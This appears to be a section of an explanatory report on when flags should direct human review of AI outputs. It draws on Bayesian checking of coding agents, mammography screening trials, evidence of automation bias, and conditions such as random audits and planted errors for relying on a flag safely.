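Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $50. In the first case, the system has a 70% chance of being right and the person 65%, so a review loses $100 on average. In the second, the system has a 90% chance and the person 99%, so a review gains $40 on average. The person should review the second case, even though the system is more confident in it.

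CoDoC, a research system from Google DeepMind, learns such a rule from past medical cases. It compares the AI's score with the doctor's verdict and the true diagnosis to find the scores at which the doctor is more reliable than the AI. The rule depends on how doctors behaved in those cases. If they become more or less careful once they know why a case was sent to them, the rule can be wrong even though the AI has not changed.

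### When is a check worth its cost?

A system can also gather more evidence before anyone decides whether to pay for a full check. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, built a program that tracks b, the probability that a piece of code is right. It starts from the model's usual success rate and updates b with results from quick, imperfect critics: a syntax check, some public tests or another language model's opinion. If a right program is worth R and a full check costs C, the expected value of checking is

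bR − C

so a check pays only when b is above C/R.

Suppose R is 100, C is 60 and b starts at 0.3. A critic passes 80% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones. If it passes this program, b rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.21), or 0.53, which is still below the 0.6 needed to justify a full check. If a second critic with the same record also passes it, b rises to 0.75, which is enough.

That second update assumes the two critics make independent mistakes. If the second merely repeats the first one's judgement, b should stay at 0.53 and the check would lose money on average. Language models may well share mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues collected predictions before any coding began, the three models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

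Papamarkou and colleagues tested their method with six models on nine sets of programming problems. When a full check cost less than about a tenth of the value of a correct program, checking everything worked best. At moderate costs, checking only the programs that passed the public tests was usually enough. Their method did best when a check cost about as much as a correct program was worth, or more. At the top of that range no check is worth its cost, so some of the method's advantage must come simply from not checking.

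The value of b just before the full check was also a useful flag. On two sets of problems, it averaged 0.87 on a ranking score where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for token probabilities. This test used one agent with one small open model, and on the easier set a plain average of the tools' results did slightly better.

One program sends the most promising code for checking, because code has no value until it passes a check. But if people will use outputs that haven't been checked, reviewers should start with the most doubtful ones.

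### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the best field evidence on using flags to direct human review. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they missed. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading.

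The AI scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each exam that scored 9 or lower, and two read each exam that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious spots on exams that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists read these exams first with the marks hidden, then with the marks shown.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
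| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The AI placed about 1% of exams in its highest-risk band, and the radiologists called back only 39% of the women in that band for further tests rather than simply accepting the flags.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12%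 reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial does show that the rate with AI support was not more than 20% higher, the limit set in advance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

This trial is strong evidence for using a flag to decide who gets a second reading. It doesn't show that people can leave unflagged work unread, because at least one radiologist read every exam. It also doesn't separate the effect of the second readings from the effect of the AI's marks.

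A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing what would happen without those readings. It followed 461,818 women, and the AI labelled 57% of the exams "normal". If a radiologist cleared an exam that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. These alerts led radiologists to 204 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. The evidence is weaker than MASAI's because the radiologists chose when to use the AI.

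Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the exams the AI labelled normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those exams. The figures leave out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

### Do reviewers relax when nothing is flagged?

The German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams labelled normal and 30 seconds on exams with no label. The label may have made them less careful, or those exams may just have been easier. The study couldn't time radiologists who worked without the AI.

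The cancer counts are more informative, because the AI also classified the control group's exams without showing anyone the result. In exams the AI considered normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 when they could see the label and 0.23 when they could not. At the second rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group's exams instead of 20. Yet they sent about 5% of these exams for group discussion in both cases, so they do not appear to have been inattentive when they saw the label. With so few cancers and no random assignment, the difference could be due to chance or to how the exams were divided between the groups.

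Controlled experiments show a larger effect. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced readers examine 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. On 14 healthy exams with false AI marks, they correctly cleared more women with the AI than without it. This may be because readers can inspect and reject a false mark, but have nothing to inspect when a mark is missing.

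The test exaggerated the problem because the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, but it still suggests that a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. A lower flagging threshold would reduce missed errors but take more of the reviewers' time. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers spent a median of 34 seconds on exams with four or more marks and 25 seconds on exams with none.

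The mix of cases reviewers see also changes how they judge them. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 old screening exams, half of them from women with cancer.

| Reading of the same exams | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
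| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists in the study gradually realised that cancer was common in their list and became quicker to suspect it. After seeing the AI's results, the radiologists changed 168 individual verdicts from suspicious to clear, and in 57 of those changes they dismissed a cancer. They changed only six from clear to suspicious.

A queue of only flagged AI outputs could make reviewers more suspicious, while a separate queue of random checks could make them less careful. Mixing flagged outputs and random checks in one queue, without labels, would avoid this difference. Reviewers could also record a verdict before seeing the flag, much as the MASAI radiologists did before seeing the AI's marks.

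Not every study finds that AI makes readers miss more. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a study of 12 radiologists and 150 exams in which AI support improved overall accuracy, with no evidence of a change in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. But readers can still dismiss correct flags, as second readers did for 13 cancers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

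Relying on flags may also weaken the skills people need to check unflagged work. Sánchez describes a study of 19 Polish doctors who performed colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. Sánchez adds that the evidence of benefit comes from large trials and the evidence of harm from small or weakly designed studies, but that researchers seldom design trials to detect harm. How far this applies to people who review code or reports is uncertain.

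### Conditions for safe review

Whether flag-directed review is safe depends on how many errors people can tolerate in the work they don't read. A flag with an AUROC of 0.9 leaves 32 errors in the batch of 1,000, which may be acceptable for summaries and unacceptable for payments. Once people have set a limit, they need the following:

- The flag misses few enough errors on the current kind of work, and people know its miss rate separately for the errors that would do most harm.
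- The review budget is large enough for the outputs that the flag picks out, after people have allowed for the cost of each error.
- Random checks of unflagged work continue for as long as anyone relies on the flag, and reviewers can't tell those checks from the others.
- Reviewers recognise errors when they see them. A team can test this by planting known errors in the queue. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors, then the 13 they found in 300 random checks suggest that there were really about 16.
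- The team has decided in advance which audit result will make it stop relying on the flag, and has people available to do the extra review.

The last condition matters because a flag may need adjusting as soon as it enters use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's mammography AI at 12 screening sites, the new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibration.

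Only the first two conditions depend mainly on the flag. The table shows how well each kind of flag meets them.

| Flag | Guaranteed limit on missed errors | Valid for unfamiliar work | Fits a small review budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores, probes and repeated answers | None | No | Yes, but many errors fall outside it |
| An agent's own report of failure | None | Unknown | Unclear, because developers rarely report false alarms |
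| Conformal threshold | Yes, on average over similar cases | No | Only with a very good score |
| Residual bound for an equation | Yes, for every case | Yes, if the equation and constants are right | Not if the bound is loose |
| Proof checker or sound verifier | Yes, for the exact statement it checks | Yes | Only if the system can prove most of its right answers |

A team can also combine flags. Suppose a sound verifier clears 700 of the 900 right outputs. That leaves 300 outputs, including all 100 errors. With the same 150 checks, random choice would find 50 errors instead of 15, and a flag with an AUROC of 0.9 would find 90 instead of 68. The flag may do worse, because the outputs that the verifier couldn't clear are probably harder to judge.
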